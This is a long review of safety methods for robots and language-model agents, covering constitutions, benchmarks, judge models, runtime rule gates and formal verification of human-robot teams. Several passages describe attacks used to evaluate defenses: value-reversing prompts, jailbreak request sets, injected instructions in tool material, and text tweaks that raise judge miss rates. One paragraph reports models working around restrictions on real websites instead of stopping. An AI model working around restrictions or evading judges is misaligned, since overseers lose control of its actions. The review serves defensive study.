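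Ordinary distance rules don't always slow production this much. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports that safety stops increased total production time by 11 percent. The stop zones were spheres around each part of the robot's arm, and they grew when the arm moved faster and shrank when it slowed. The two results come from different tasks, and the losses depend on how often people come close, so a robot that someone passes twice an hour can keep a much larger safety distance than one that shares a bench with a person.

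Agents in a team may all stay safe but never finish their task. Guo and colleagues tested their safety controller on simulated vehicles and drones. In one drone task, a simple controller that steered straight toward the goal kept 74 percent of the drones safe. Adding the safety controller raised this to 99.6 percent, but only 43 percent reached their goals safely, so more than half avoided every collision without arriving. In a task with vehicles that steered like bicycles, adding the safety controller reduced the share that arrived safely from 59 to 55 percent.

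Guo and colleagues then added a learned planner that gave each agent a series of intermediate destinations. The share of agents that arrived safely rose to 94 percent in the drone task and 65 percent in the vehicle task. Across six tasks, between 98.6 and 99.9 percent of agents stayed safe throughout, although the proof might suggest 100 percent. The researchers attribute the failures to differences between the proof and the program, which updates its commands in steps and tracks only the three nearest neighbors. The simulations included no people, who often resolve a standoff in a corridor by stepping aside or waving the other person through.

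## Enforcing rules on agents driven by language models

The controllers that keep a robot arm away from a technician compare a measured distance with a calculated one. By contrast, a large language model driving an agent receives text that describes its task, tools and rules, and it generates more text, some of which a program carries out as actions. A rule such as "never email a customer's personal details to an outsider" is one sentence among many in the model's input, and it makes the forbidden action less likely but not impossible.

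Designers can enforce a rule in three ways. They can train the model to follow it or include it in the model's instructions. They can have a second model judge each proposed action. Or they can place ordinary code between the agent and its tools, such as a program that compares the address on every outgoing email with a list of approved recipients. The code applies the rule the same way every time, but it can't easily tell whether an email contains personal details. A language model often can tell, though it makes mistakes.

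### Constitutions for robots

In 2009, roboticists asked about building Asimov's laws into robots objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed this obstacle. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls a list of plain-language rules placed before every request to the model a "constitution". The paper doesn't recommend one constitution for all robots, because a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are around, while a hospital needs robots that keep working near people.

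Sermanet and colleagues had models generate rules from pictures of dangerous situations. Given an ordinary image of a home or office, a model that handles both images and text suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The first model then invents several situations for the picture, writes good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." The situation matters because a demolition robot may have good reason to pick up the chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the table does not.

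Generating rules one picture at a time produces many that overlap. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and add a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict. A model can then amend each rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives a bad result and rewriting the rule to handle it. For example, a robot that obeys the First Law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because cutting injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimize harm instead, which is more sensible but means the robot now has to weigh one harm against another.

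### The ASIMOV benchmark

To test constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. Some questions use the altered images, some come from injury reports collected by about 100 US hospitals, and others present ethical dilemmas, including scenes from science fiction. Each question asks a model whether an instruction is undesirable or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. The model's score is the percentage of its answers that match human judgments.

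The researchers tested each constitution in two modes. In the adversarial mode, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. These are some of the results for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules given to the model | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
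| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

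The best average is 84.3 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for a model without rules, but most of the gap comes from the adversarial mode. In that mode, a model with no constitution has only its reversed values to guide it. It also answers a vaguer question, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge puts it at a disadvantage. In normal mode, the longest constitution adds only 4.1 percentage points, and two short rules do slightly better.

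Long constitutions mainly help when something has corrupted the model's values. A rule against leaving a fenced area works even with corrupted values, because applying it takes no sense of good and bad. But including almost 300,000 characters of rules in every request slows the robot down, and few people will read them all. That weakens one of the main arguments for written rules, that people can inspect and change them. Amendments don't reliably help either, since adding ten of them to Asimov's laws made the laws score worse.

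Even the best score in normal mode leaves about one answer in nine wrong, and the errors go in both directions. In a live video test, the model correctly objected to cutting a hand with a knife but also objected to cutting a banana, which it considered fragile.

A model that scores well at recognizing violations when asked about them may still commit one during a task. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reports that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Cutting off access protects the websites even if a model ignores its instructions.

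### Later tests of robot safety

Later versions of the benchmark test skills closer to those a robot needs. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can estimate how likely and how severe an injury is, respect a particular robot's limits, and respond to an accident that is about to happen. In one task, the model is told that each of its arms can carry 10 kilograms and must account for this limit when it points to objects in a picture. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

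Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no questions and tests of rule-following don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences of actions. The sequences matter because a robot can reach a dangerous position through a series of moves that are each acceptable on their own.

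Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. The main safety figure from the release is for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 99.5 percent of attacks of this kind, compared with 82 percent for an earlier robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), describes the 99.5 percent figure as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, but EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) notes that the company did not say so.

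Under either reading, the figure measures whether a model refuses bad requests, not whether a robot moves safely. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Parada's July announcement also says that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot when someone comes too close. But Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that its models' ability to stop for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system." A factory therefore needs a certified distance monitor that works independently of the language model.

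### A second model as judge

A second model can check the decisions of the language model that controls an agent. Sermanet and colleagues tried this on seven driving situations from earlier research, in which attackers had manipulated a language model into producing a dangerous command, such as driving into a pedestrian. The second model judged each command using the camera images. Without a constitution or special instructions, it caught five of the seven. With a prompt to reason step by step and a reminder that the situation was real, it caught all seven.

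Seven cases are too few to justify much confidence. A judge that catches only two thirds of dangerous commands would still catch all seven about 6 percent of the time. All the commands were dangerous, so a judge that rejected everything would also have scored perfectly.

Other reasons besides this test support using a separate judge. The judge's instructions stay fixed, and the program can mark exactly where the command under review begins and ends, so the judge can examine the command rather than obey it. An attacker would also have to mislead both models. Sermanet and colleagues go further and propose a physically separate "safety brain" that controls what reaches the robot's motors, but they have not built it.

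### Rules in ordinary code

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small programming language for rules that apply while an agent is running. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one covers money transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not." Suppose a user tells her agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son. The language model proposes a transfer. Before any money moves, AgentSpec intercepts the transfer and runs is_to_family_member, a short function that returns true or false. If the recipient is her son, the transfer goes ahead. If the model has chosen a colleague named Bob, the agent pauses and asks her to confirm. The model doesn't control whether the rule applies, much as an agent under KAoS can't opt out of a policy rule.

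A rule can also take effect when the agent's surroundings change or when it finishes a task. A rule with several conditions is enforced only if all of them are true. Besides asking the user, AgentSpec can stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. Reconsidering gives the weakest protection because it returns the decision to the model that made the mistake.

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a programming agent that received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79 percent. In two categories the rules flagged nothing because the agent had written harmless code instead of following the instruction. Without those two categories, the share is 91 percent, in line with the "over 90%" that Wang and colleagues report. Most of the remaining misses were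 programs that could leak information indirectly; the rules flagged only 3 of these 25 programs. The researchers judged 58 of all the flagged programs, about one in six, to be harmless.

The second test used an agent that controls a robot. It completed none of the hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories when the rules were enforced, compared with up to 79 percent of those in a category, such as tasks that break objects, without the rules. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 percent. One rule alone, which stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that shouldn't get wet, prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. In a third test, a self-driving system obeyed the traffic laws in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the programming agent needed about 25 seconds for a task.

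Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can stop anticipated dangers, but they are weaker evidence that it can stop new ones. The researchers also tested whether a model could write the rules by giving a few examples to OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

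The results for the robot are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that o1's rules stopped 95.56 percent of risky cases, but they also report a recall of 70.96 percent, which would mean that the rules missed 29 percent of the unsafe cases. Some of the rules were too narrow and others too broad. One rule meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant.

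### What a guard can guarantee

No guard that checks actions one at a time can enforce every rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) presents a theory of which rules such a guard can enforce. The guard, called a *gate*, is a program that allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action, given a record of the actions already carried out. A rule is defined as the set of infinite action sequences it permits. A gate is *sound* if the agent can never break the rule, whatever it proposes. A gate is *transparent* if it never interferes with an agent that is following the rule. A gate can easily have just one of these properties, since blocking everything is sound and allowing everything is transparent.

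Ray's main theorem gives two conditions that must hold for a gate to be both sound and transparent. The rule must be a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so that every violation happens at an identifiable point. The gate must also have enough memory to recognize whether the actions so far are acceptable. If both conditions hold, the gate can track the sequence of actions and block any action that would make it unacceptable. An agent that follows the rule never proposes such an action, so the gate never blocks that agent.

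If a rule is not a safety property, some sequence of steps breaks it even though the agent could still comply after each step. A transparent gate has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden sequence. For example, no such gate can enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. It can't reverse a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would interfere with agents that would have sent the confirmation.

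Ray applies the theory to an assistant that handles email and payments. A gate can exactly enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient using only a running total for each one. It can also exactly enforce a rule against sending anything after the user withdraws permission, using only a record of the withdrawal. But to enforce the rule against emailing personal information to people who are not on an approved list, a program has to decide what counts as personal information. The theorem assumes an "oracle" that always answers such questions correctly. In practice a language model answers them, and the guarantee doesn't cover its mistakes.

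Ray also proves that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test whether either is zero, no algorithm can determine in every case whether a set of rules forbids anything. An algorithm can always determine this if counters only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Spending limits and withdrawn permissions fit these restrictions, so designers lose little by accepting them.

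### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a violation or block a harmless action. Making it stricter reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and small error rates add up over a long task. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed action is a violation, *β* the probability that the judge misses a violation, and *H* the number of actions. If the actions are independent, the probability that at least one violation gets through is

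1 − (1 − *qβ*)^*H*

With *q* = 0.05, *β* = 0.1 and 20 actions, this is 9.5 percent, even though the judge catches nine violations out of ten.

Ray shows how to certify a limit on this risk with conformal calibration, the statistical method that Thumm and colleagues used to predict human movement. To keep the probability of an unsafe task at or below *δ*, the designers test the judge on known violations and make it strict enough to miss at most a fraction *δ*/*H* of them. For a 5 percent risk over 20 actions, the judge can miss at most 0.25 percent. The method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) from *n* examples, so the designers would need at least 399 known violations. Ray also describes a version that calibrates on whole tasks and avoids dividing by *H*.

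Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations, and used half of the examples for calibration. At a target of 5 percent for a single action, every judge had to block everything. Even a perfect judge would have had to do so, because certifying 5 percent takes at least 19 violations and half of 35 is only 17 or 18. At 10 percent, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of the violations but also blocked 78 percent of the harmless instructions. That result reflects the quality of the judge as well as the small sample.

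The certificate is valid only if violations during deployment resemble those used for calibration. When Ray slightly changed the text that the judges read, without changing the instruction under review, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each action by *η*, the guaranteed limit weakens from *δ* to *δ* + *Hη*, where *H* is the number of actions. With 20 actions and an increase of 5 percentage points, *Hη* is 1 and the guarantee is worthless.

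Blocking an action also affects what the agent does next, as Anthropic's October report suggests. Ray ran a local agent through 949 tasks without a gate and again with each of two gates. The agent faced attacks hidden in the material it worked with.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

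The strict gate prevented most attacks but blocked more than three quarters of all actions. The lenient gate blocked far fewer, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the 22 to the way blocking changes the agent's later behavior, although language models can also vary between runs. Designers therefore can't predict how well a gate will work from recordings of an agent that never had one.

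### Guards for physical robots

A robot's plan may be safe when a guard approves it and become dangerous a few seconds later, for example if someone steps into the robot's path. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts a separate layer of software between a robot's language model and its actions. The layer checks each action before it starts, monitors it while it runs, can return the robot to a safe state, and lets a person take over.

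In 1,000 simulated trials, this layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions. When conditions changed during an action, robots without the layer always continued unsafely, while robots with it did so in 22.2 percent of cases. The robot recovered in 90.7 percent of cases. Qin and colleagues also tested imitations of RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans in two stages, and of a filter based on a constitution. These imitations stopped forbidden actions in advance about as well as the layer did, but they never detected a problem that arose later.

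Simulations can't show how well the monitor would work with a real robot's sensors. Even in simulation, the robot continued unsafely in more than a fifth of the cases where conditions changed, a rate that would be unacceptable beside a person.

*Concept and Prototype of an “Asimov Box” for Safeguarding Robots* (Glaser, Bodrova and Silver, presented at Princeton University, April 2026) describes a design that allows for the possibility that a robot's operator wants to cause harm. The design borrows from nuclear inspections, where the host and the inspectors each supply part of a measuring device. One side of the box contains the robot's language model, which tries to help the operator. It sends commands over a one-way connection to the other side, which checks them against the rules and may change them before they reach the motors. The operator can't persuade the checking side to make an exception,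 because it never receives the operator's request.

The checking program, KnowDanger, can also request a physical test. In the demonstration, a four-legged Spot robot receives an order to put a metal cube into a shipping container. The cube may be aluminum or uranium, and the robot can use a scale and a Geiger counter. KnowDanger estimates how likely a test is to change its decision and how much that change would matter, and it runs the test only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of testing. Weighing the cube would be a good choice because uranium is about seven times as dense as aluminum. The robot carries out the order if the result shows that it is safe. KnowDanger silently drops any order that is unsafe or that it can't verify.

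The presentation gives no error rates, so it shows only that the idea can work. Silently dropping an order gives a hostile operator no clues, but it also leaves an honest teammate waiting for a robot that won't act.

### When each agent passes its own check

Ray's theorem assumes a single gate that checks every action. In a team, each agent may have its own gate with its own record. Suppose a company allows at most $1,000 a day in payments to any supplier, and two purchasing agents each pay the same supplier $600 on the same day. Each gate counts only $600 and allows the payment, so the supplier receives $1,200. A gate can enforce this limit only if it counts the whole team's payments. It also has to reserve the money when it approves a payment. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass, as happened with the two softbots that each deleted one copy of the same file.

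A shared total doesn't help when the harm comes from the combined meaning of several actions. One agent might send a contractor a list of patient numbers and diagnoses, and another might send the same contractor a list of patient numbers and names. Neither message connects a name with a diagnosis, so both pass a check for medical information about named people. But the contractor can match the two lists. To prevent this, a judge would have to see both messages and recognize the connection.

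Agents can also lose information when they hand over work. If one agent reads an instruction in an email and passes it on as a task, the next agent may not be able to tell whether the user or a stranger wrote it. One of Ray's experiments measured how much knowing the source helps, using 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and instructions. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user. In the other, it came from text returned by a tool, which gave the agent no authority to act. A judge given only the action can do no better than chance, or 50 percent. When the judges were also given the instruction's source, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized case as more suspicious in 96.7 percent of pairs, while a model with 3 billion parameters did so in only 56.1 percent.

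If the first agent's summary leaves out the source, the better judge therefore loses its entire advantage. Ray tested single agents, so the experiment doesn't show how often teams lose this information. The danger is realistic, though, since some agents in *Agents of Chaos* carried out requests from people who were not their owners, even when those people asked them directly.

Agents may also accept a teammate's message as fact. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a constitution can't protect a robot whose only information is a false description. If the robot is told to deliver a cake but the package contains a bomb, it has no reason to apply a rule about bombs. In a team, the false description may be an honest mistake. An inventory agent might list a drum of solvent as water, leading a delivery robot to leave it beside a heater. The robot would have obeyed every rule about flammable liquids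 as far as it could tell, and the inventory agent wouldn't have moved anything.

The robot can check physical facts itself, as Spot does with the cube, but it can't check this way whether a manager approved a payment. That approval has to reach the gate directly from the manager's account, because any agent that passes it on as text could have misunderstood it or made it up.

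## Verifying teams that include people

A gate checks a team's actions one at a time while the team works. Before deployment, engineers also need to know whether any sequence of actions by the whole team, including its people, could break a constraint. Tests cover only the sequences that somebody thinks to try. In *model checking*, a program searches every state that a simplified, finite model of the team can reach. It either shows that no run of the model violates a stated property or returns a counterexample, a step-by-step run that does.

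For example, suppose the arm at the workbench is either holding a part or open, the technician's hand is either on the part or off it, and a grip sensor reads either "yes" or "no." The arm opens only when the sensor reads "yes." The property to check is that the arm never opens while her hand is off the part. A model checker could return this counterexample:

1. She grips the part.
2. The sensor reading changes to "yes."
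3. She lets go to pick up a dropped screw.
4. The arm opens before the reading changes back, and the part falls.

No component has failed, and testers could easily miss the problem if the reading is out of date for only a few milliseconds.

No single moment can violate a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens. A finite model that runs forever must eventually repeat a state, so the checker searches for a counterexample in the form of a loop where the required event never happens. If the property is that the technician eventually receives the part, the checker can find a loop in which she never reaches for it. The engineers can exclude this loop only by assuming that she eventually reaches for the part.

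### How joint models grow

The workbench model has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint states, because the states of its three components can occur in any combination. A workshop with ten such benches has 8¹⁰, or more than a billion. Researchers call this growth *state explosion*. Timing adds even more states, since a model that counts tenths of a second needs separate states for different clock readings.

Engineers can shrink a model through *abstraction*, leaving out details that don't affect the property being checked. If the ten benches are identical and share nothing, checking one bench, which has 8 states, covers them all.

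If a trolley robot serves every bench, the benches affect one another. Engineers can then use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which they check one bench assuming that the trolley stays out while the arm is moving, and separately check that the trolley does stay out. This replaces one enormous search with a few small ones. But circular assumptions can hide a deadlock. If the arm waits for the trolley to leave and the trolley waits for the arm to finish, both checks succeed because each assumes the other machine goes first, but neither machine ever moves.

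Engineers can't do the second check on a person, because a person has no program to inspect. A proof for the arm may assume that the technician's hand never moves faster than 2 meters per second, but engineers can only measure how people move and watch for exceptions.

### People as agents in Brahms

A model checker needs a description of the person in the same form as those of the robots. *Towards the Verification of Human-Robot Teams* (Fisher, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) proposed using Brahms, a language for simulating people at work that NASA had developed further for space missions. A Brahms agent, whether a person or a robot, has stored "beliefs" and rules that start an activity when the beliefs match a condition. In one example, a person walks to a chosen diner once a hunger variable exceeds 20.

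Fisher and colleagues wanted to check teams such as an astronaut and a robot on Mars. The robot plans to photograph two locations, and the astronaut interrupts it to request a third. The researchers listed several properties, including that the robot switches to the new request immediately, that it resumes its original tasks when the astronaut tells it to, and that all three photographs are eventually available. The last property depends on the astronaut, because if she interrupts the robot before it takes the first two photographs and never tells it to resume, it may never take them.

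This was still a plan in 2009, when *Formal verification of human-robot teamwork* (Bordini, Fisher and Sierhuis) described the work as ongoing research. One obstacle was that Brahms had no exact mathematical definition of what its statements do, so nobody could show that a translation into a model checker's language was faithful. Stocker, Sierhuis and colleagues supplied that definition in 2011. Stocker then built a translator for the model checker Spin and tried it on two invented teams in *Towards the Formal Verification of Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (2013).

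The first team looks after Bob, a man with dementia. A robot brings him food and medicine, a software agent monitors the house, and a human care worker comes if he doesn't take his medicine. One property to verify was that the care worker arrives within two hours of being called. Spin confirmed it only when her other duties took less than two hours. The guarantee therefore depends on her workload, which the robot's designers don't control.

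Another property was meant to ensure that the house agent learns when Bob has missed his medicine. Stocker wrote it as F(*missed* → *informed*), where F means "at some time." But an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a single moment at which Bob has not missed his medicine satisfies the formula, even if he misses it later and the house agent never finds out. The intended property is G(*missed* → F *informed*), where G means "always," which requires that the house agent be informed after every missed dose. The original formula passed the check in Spin, but that is little evidence that the house agent learns of missed doses.

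In the second team, a doctor, two nurses, their three digital assistants and a robot care for five patients. Spin found a run in which a patient's water jug stayed low for too long. The robot had taken the jug away and refilled it, but the simulated patient had not registered that it was gone, kept drinking from it, and reset the water level to nearly empty. After Stocker corrected this, the check failed again because a monitor could time only one jug at once. Both counterexamples exposed mistakes in the model, which is a common and useful result, rather than a danger in a hospital.

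Spin also confirmed that no patient dies in the model, where staff follow fixed protocols and a patient always survives a heart attack if a nurse, the doctor and the robot all arrive in time. The result therefore shows that the alarm reaches everyone in time and that the protocols work together. It can't show what happens if the doctor is busy with another emergency.

Only one patient could have a heart attack, and Stocker could add only three possible times for it before the check ran out of memory. Much of the memory problem came from the translation. In a separate test, one counter rose to 800 while a second could rise or stay the same at each step. The counters have only about 321,000 combinations of values, but the check still ran out of memory because the translated program also passed through many internal states at every step.

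### An astronaut and a rover

*Formal Verification of Astronaut-Rover Teams for Planetary Surface Operations* (Webster, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) applies the same translator to a team of one astronaut and one rover. The astronaut may build structures, survey rocks, request a video, return to the habitat or dismiss the rover. The rover has to notice what she is doing and either help her or find useful work of its own.

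The first model covered a 12-hour working day and was too complex to check in a reasonable time. The researchers shortened the day to five hours, reasoning that the remaining hours only repeated the same choices. The shorter model still produced 1.1 to 1.5 million states for each of the four main properties and took up to 70 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory to check. The shorter day is sensible for checking how the rover responds to each choice, but it would hide any problem that builds up over a long day, such as a draining battery or a tired astronaut.

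The astronaut takes up each activity with a probability of 25 percent, which the researchers chose to produce an interesting variety of simulations. This number did not affect the checks, because Spin explores both outcomes of a choice as long as neither has a probability of 0. That is useful when engineers have no data about people, but it means Spin can show only that a failure is possible, not how often it would occur.

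The researchers first tested whether their astronaut behaved as intended, using formulas of the form F(*the astronaut has goal x*) for six activities. Taken literally, such a formula holds only if she adopts the goal on every run, but she is free to skip it. The researchers call these checks "reachability-style," so the checks probably showed only that she could choose each activity.

One safety-critical requirement was that the rover film the astronaut when she leaves through the airlock. The formula requires that whenever she decides to leave, the rover eventually starts a video stream. Spin verified this, but the formula is a liveness property in Lamport's sense, so a rover that started filming after she had closed the airlock behind her would satisfy it. A deadline, or a rule that the airlock stays shut until filming starts, would express the safety requirement better.

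### Adding probabilities and movement

Engineers need a model with probabilities to calculate how likely a failure is. A probabilistic model checker computes the exact chance that a property holds in such a model, so the accuracy of the answer depends on the probabilities people enter.

Movement and fatigue change continuously, and engineers can represent them with *hybrid automata*, which combine distinct modes with quantities that vary within each mode. For example, a model of the technician might switch between a working mode, in which her fatigue rises, and a resting mode, in which it falls. Chakraborty and colleagues report that Lestingi and colleagues modeled people, robots and their decisions this way. They used *statistical* model checking, which runs many random simulations of the model and estimates how often the property holds. This avoids an exhaustive search but can miss rare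 failures.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) point out in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* that methods based on hybrid automata scale poorly as an agent's decisions become more complex. They analyze the system's decision-making component. This analysis can show that an agent makes the right choice given its information, but other methods are needed to establish whether that information is accurate.

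Engineers can check a robot's ethical rules in this way too. Suppose a rescue robot like Winfield and colleagues' starts midway between two people. It must get three steps closer to one of them to save that person, and it has five steps before both fall. If it can choose a new direction at every step, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible runs, and it reaches nobody in 18 of them. A model checker would return one of these 18, such as left, right, left, right, left. If the designers make the robot keep to its first choice, only two runs are possible, and it saves someone in both.

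The checker can therefore prove that the revised robot always saves one person, but people still have to decide whether its rule is acceptable.

### Three methods on one handover

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) examines a single handover task using model checking, simulation and physical trials. The robot, BERT 2, picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

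The main requirement was a success rate of at least 95 percent for a factory, or 60 percent for a research laboratory. Others were that the robot hand over the leg if the person is ready but not otherwise, that it always reach a decision in time, and that it start at a restricted speed. The three methods initially gave very different success rates:

| | Model checking | Simulation | Physical trials |
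|---|---|---|---|
| First results | 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The simulated robot dropped the leg in about 20 percent of attempts. When the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, it failed three times. The simulation had used default values for properties such as weight and friction, and using more realistic values removed most of the error.

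The formal model had a less obvious fault. Webster and colleagues had guessed that each sensor was right 95 percent of the time, and they let the robot keep taking readings for up to 100 seconds. A wrong reading hardly mattered, because the next one would probably be right. When they replaced the guesses with failure rates from the trials, the calculated success rate stayed at almost 100 percent. The trials had measured how often a sensor failed during a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each reading. When the researchers allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90 percent and the model shrank from 31,120 states to 15,614.

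They then added failures of the gripper and of the software that plans the arm's movements. The final result is the product of the chances that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the gripper and the planning software all work:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

Webster and colleagues conclude that the agreement between the three methods increases confidence in the 88 percent success rate. The agreement does show that they had found the main causes of failure. But they had adjusted the other two methods using the same 100 trials, so it isn't independent evidence for that rate. If the trials were independent, 88 successes in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 80 and 93 percent, so the robot fairly clearly doesn't meet the factory requirement.

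The people in the trials were also unusually well prepared. Eight of the ten volunteers had experience in robotics, and all practiced until they had succeeded three times in a row. Even so, two volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures. The formal model assumes that the person never loses interest and always looks, reaches and pulls correctly. But seven of the 12 failures occurred because a volunteer pulled too gently for the pressure sensor to register. The model counts these as sensor errors, so its figure for sensor errors partly reflects how people pull. In the simulation, the researchers lowered the minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error until the failures roughly matched.

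### What the handover tests missed

The most important safety requirement was that the robot not hand over the leg unless the person was ready. The trials didn't test this because everyone was always ready. The simulation passed in all 53 tests where the requirement applied, but it defined "ready" by the sensor readings, so it couldn't detect cases where the sensors were wrong.

The model checker calculated a probability of 1 that the requirement would be met. However, Webster and colleagues had set the rate of false positives (sensors wrongly indicating that the person is ready) to zero because they had seen none in the trials. The trials included no unready people, so they could not have produced any false positives. None of the three methods therefore established whether the robot might drop the leg while someone is looking away.

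The repeated readings in the first model show why this matters. Suppose the person has a hand on the leg and is pulling, but looks away. If each sensor is 95 percent accurate, as originally guessed, the chance that all three indicate readiness is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 4.5 percent per reading. Over ten independent readings, the chance of a wrongful release is about 37 percent. Repeated checks make success almost certain when the person is ready, but they also make a wrongful release more likely when she isn't.

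The methods complemented one another better on other requirements. In one of 500 simulations, the robot's control program crashed because it couldn't connect to the planning software. If this happens in 0.2 percent of handovers, there is an 82 percent chance that it won't occur in 100 physical trials. Simulations took about 69 seconds each, so the researchers could run enough of them to find it.

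The robot also moved too fast when returning to its starting position in 20 of 98 physical trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model contained no speeds, so it could not reveal this problem. The simulated person never came within 10 centimeters of the robot, so only the physical trials tested the speed limit for close contact. The robot kept to that limit in all 90 trials where the researchers could check it.

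### A monitor with a proof

Engineers usually apply model checking to a model built separately from the robot's software, and the two may differ. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) avoids this problem for one component, a safety monitor for robots that work with people. The monitor is written in Lean 4, a language in which engineers can run definitions as software and write computer-checked proofs about those same definitions.

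The monitor's input includes the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the force between them and whether someone has given an emergency signal. From these it assigns one of four risk levels: safe, warning, danger or emergency. A fixed table determines which of four interventions each level permits:

| Risk | Continue | Reduce speed | Protective stop | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
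| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency | No | No | No | Yes |

The monitor then selects the mildest permitted intervention. Suppose the engineers set the warning distance to 1.5 meters, the stopping distance to 0.5 meters, the maximum speed to 1 meter per second and the maximum force to 140 newtons. The sensors show that the technician is 1.2 meters away, the arm is moving at 0.6 meters per second and the force is 160 newtons.

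The monitor first checks distance. Since 1.2 meters is between the two limits, the risk is "warning." It then checks whether anything else raises the risk. There is no emergency signal and the speed is acceptable, but the force is too high, so the risk becomes "danger." The table now allows a protective stop or an emergency stop, and the monitor selects the protective stop. The readings contradict each other, because the arm can't press on someone more than a meter away, but the monitor stops the arm without needing to identify which sensor is wrong.

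Rashid proved several theorems about the monitor, which hold for every possible reading and every choice of limits:

- *Policy soundness*: the chosen intervention is always one that the table permits.
- *Safe continuation*: the monitor lets the robot continue unchanged only if the assessed risk is "safe."
- *Minimal intervention*: no permitted intervention is milder than the chosen one.

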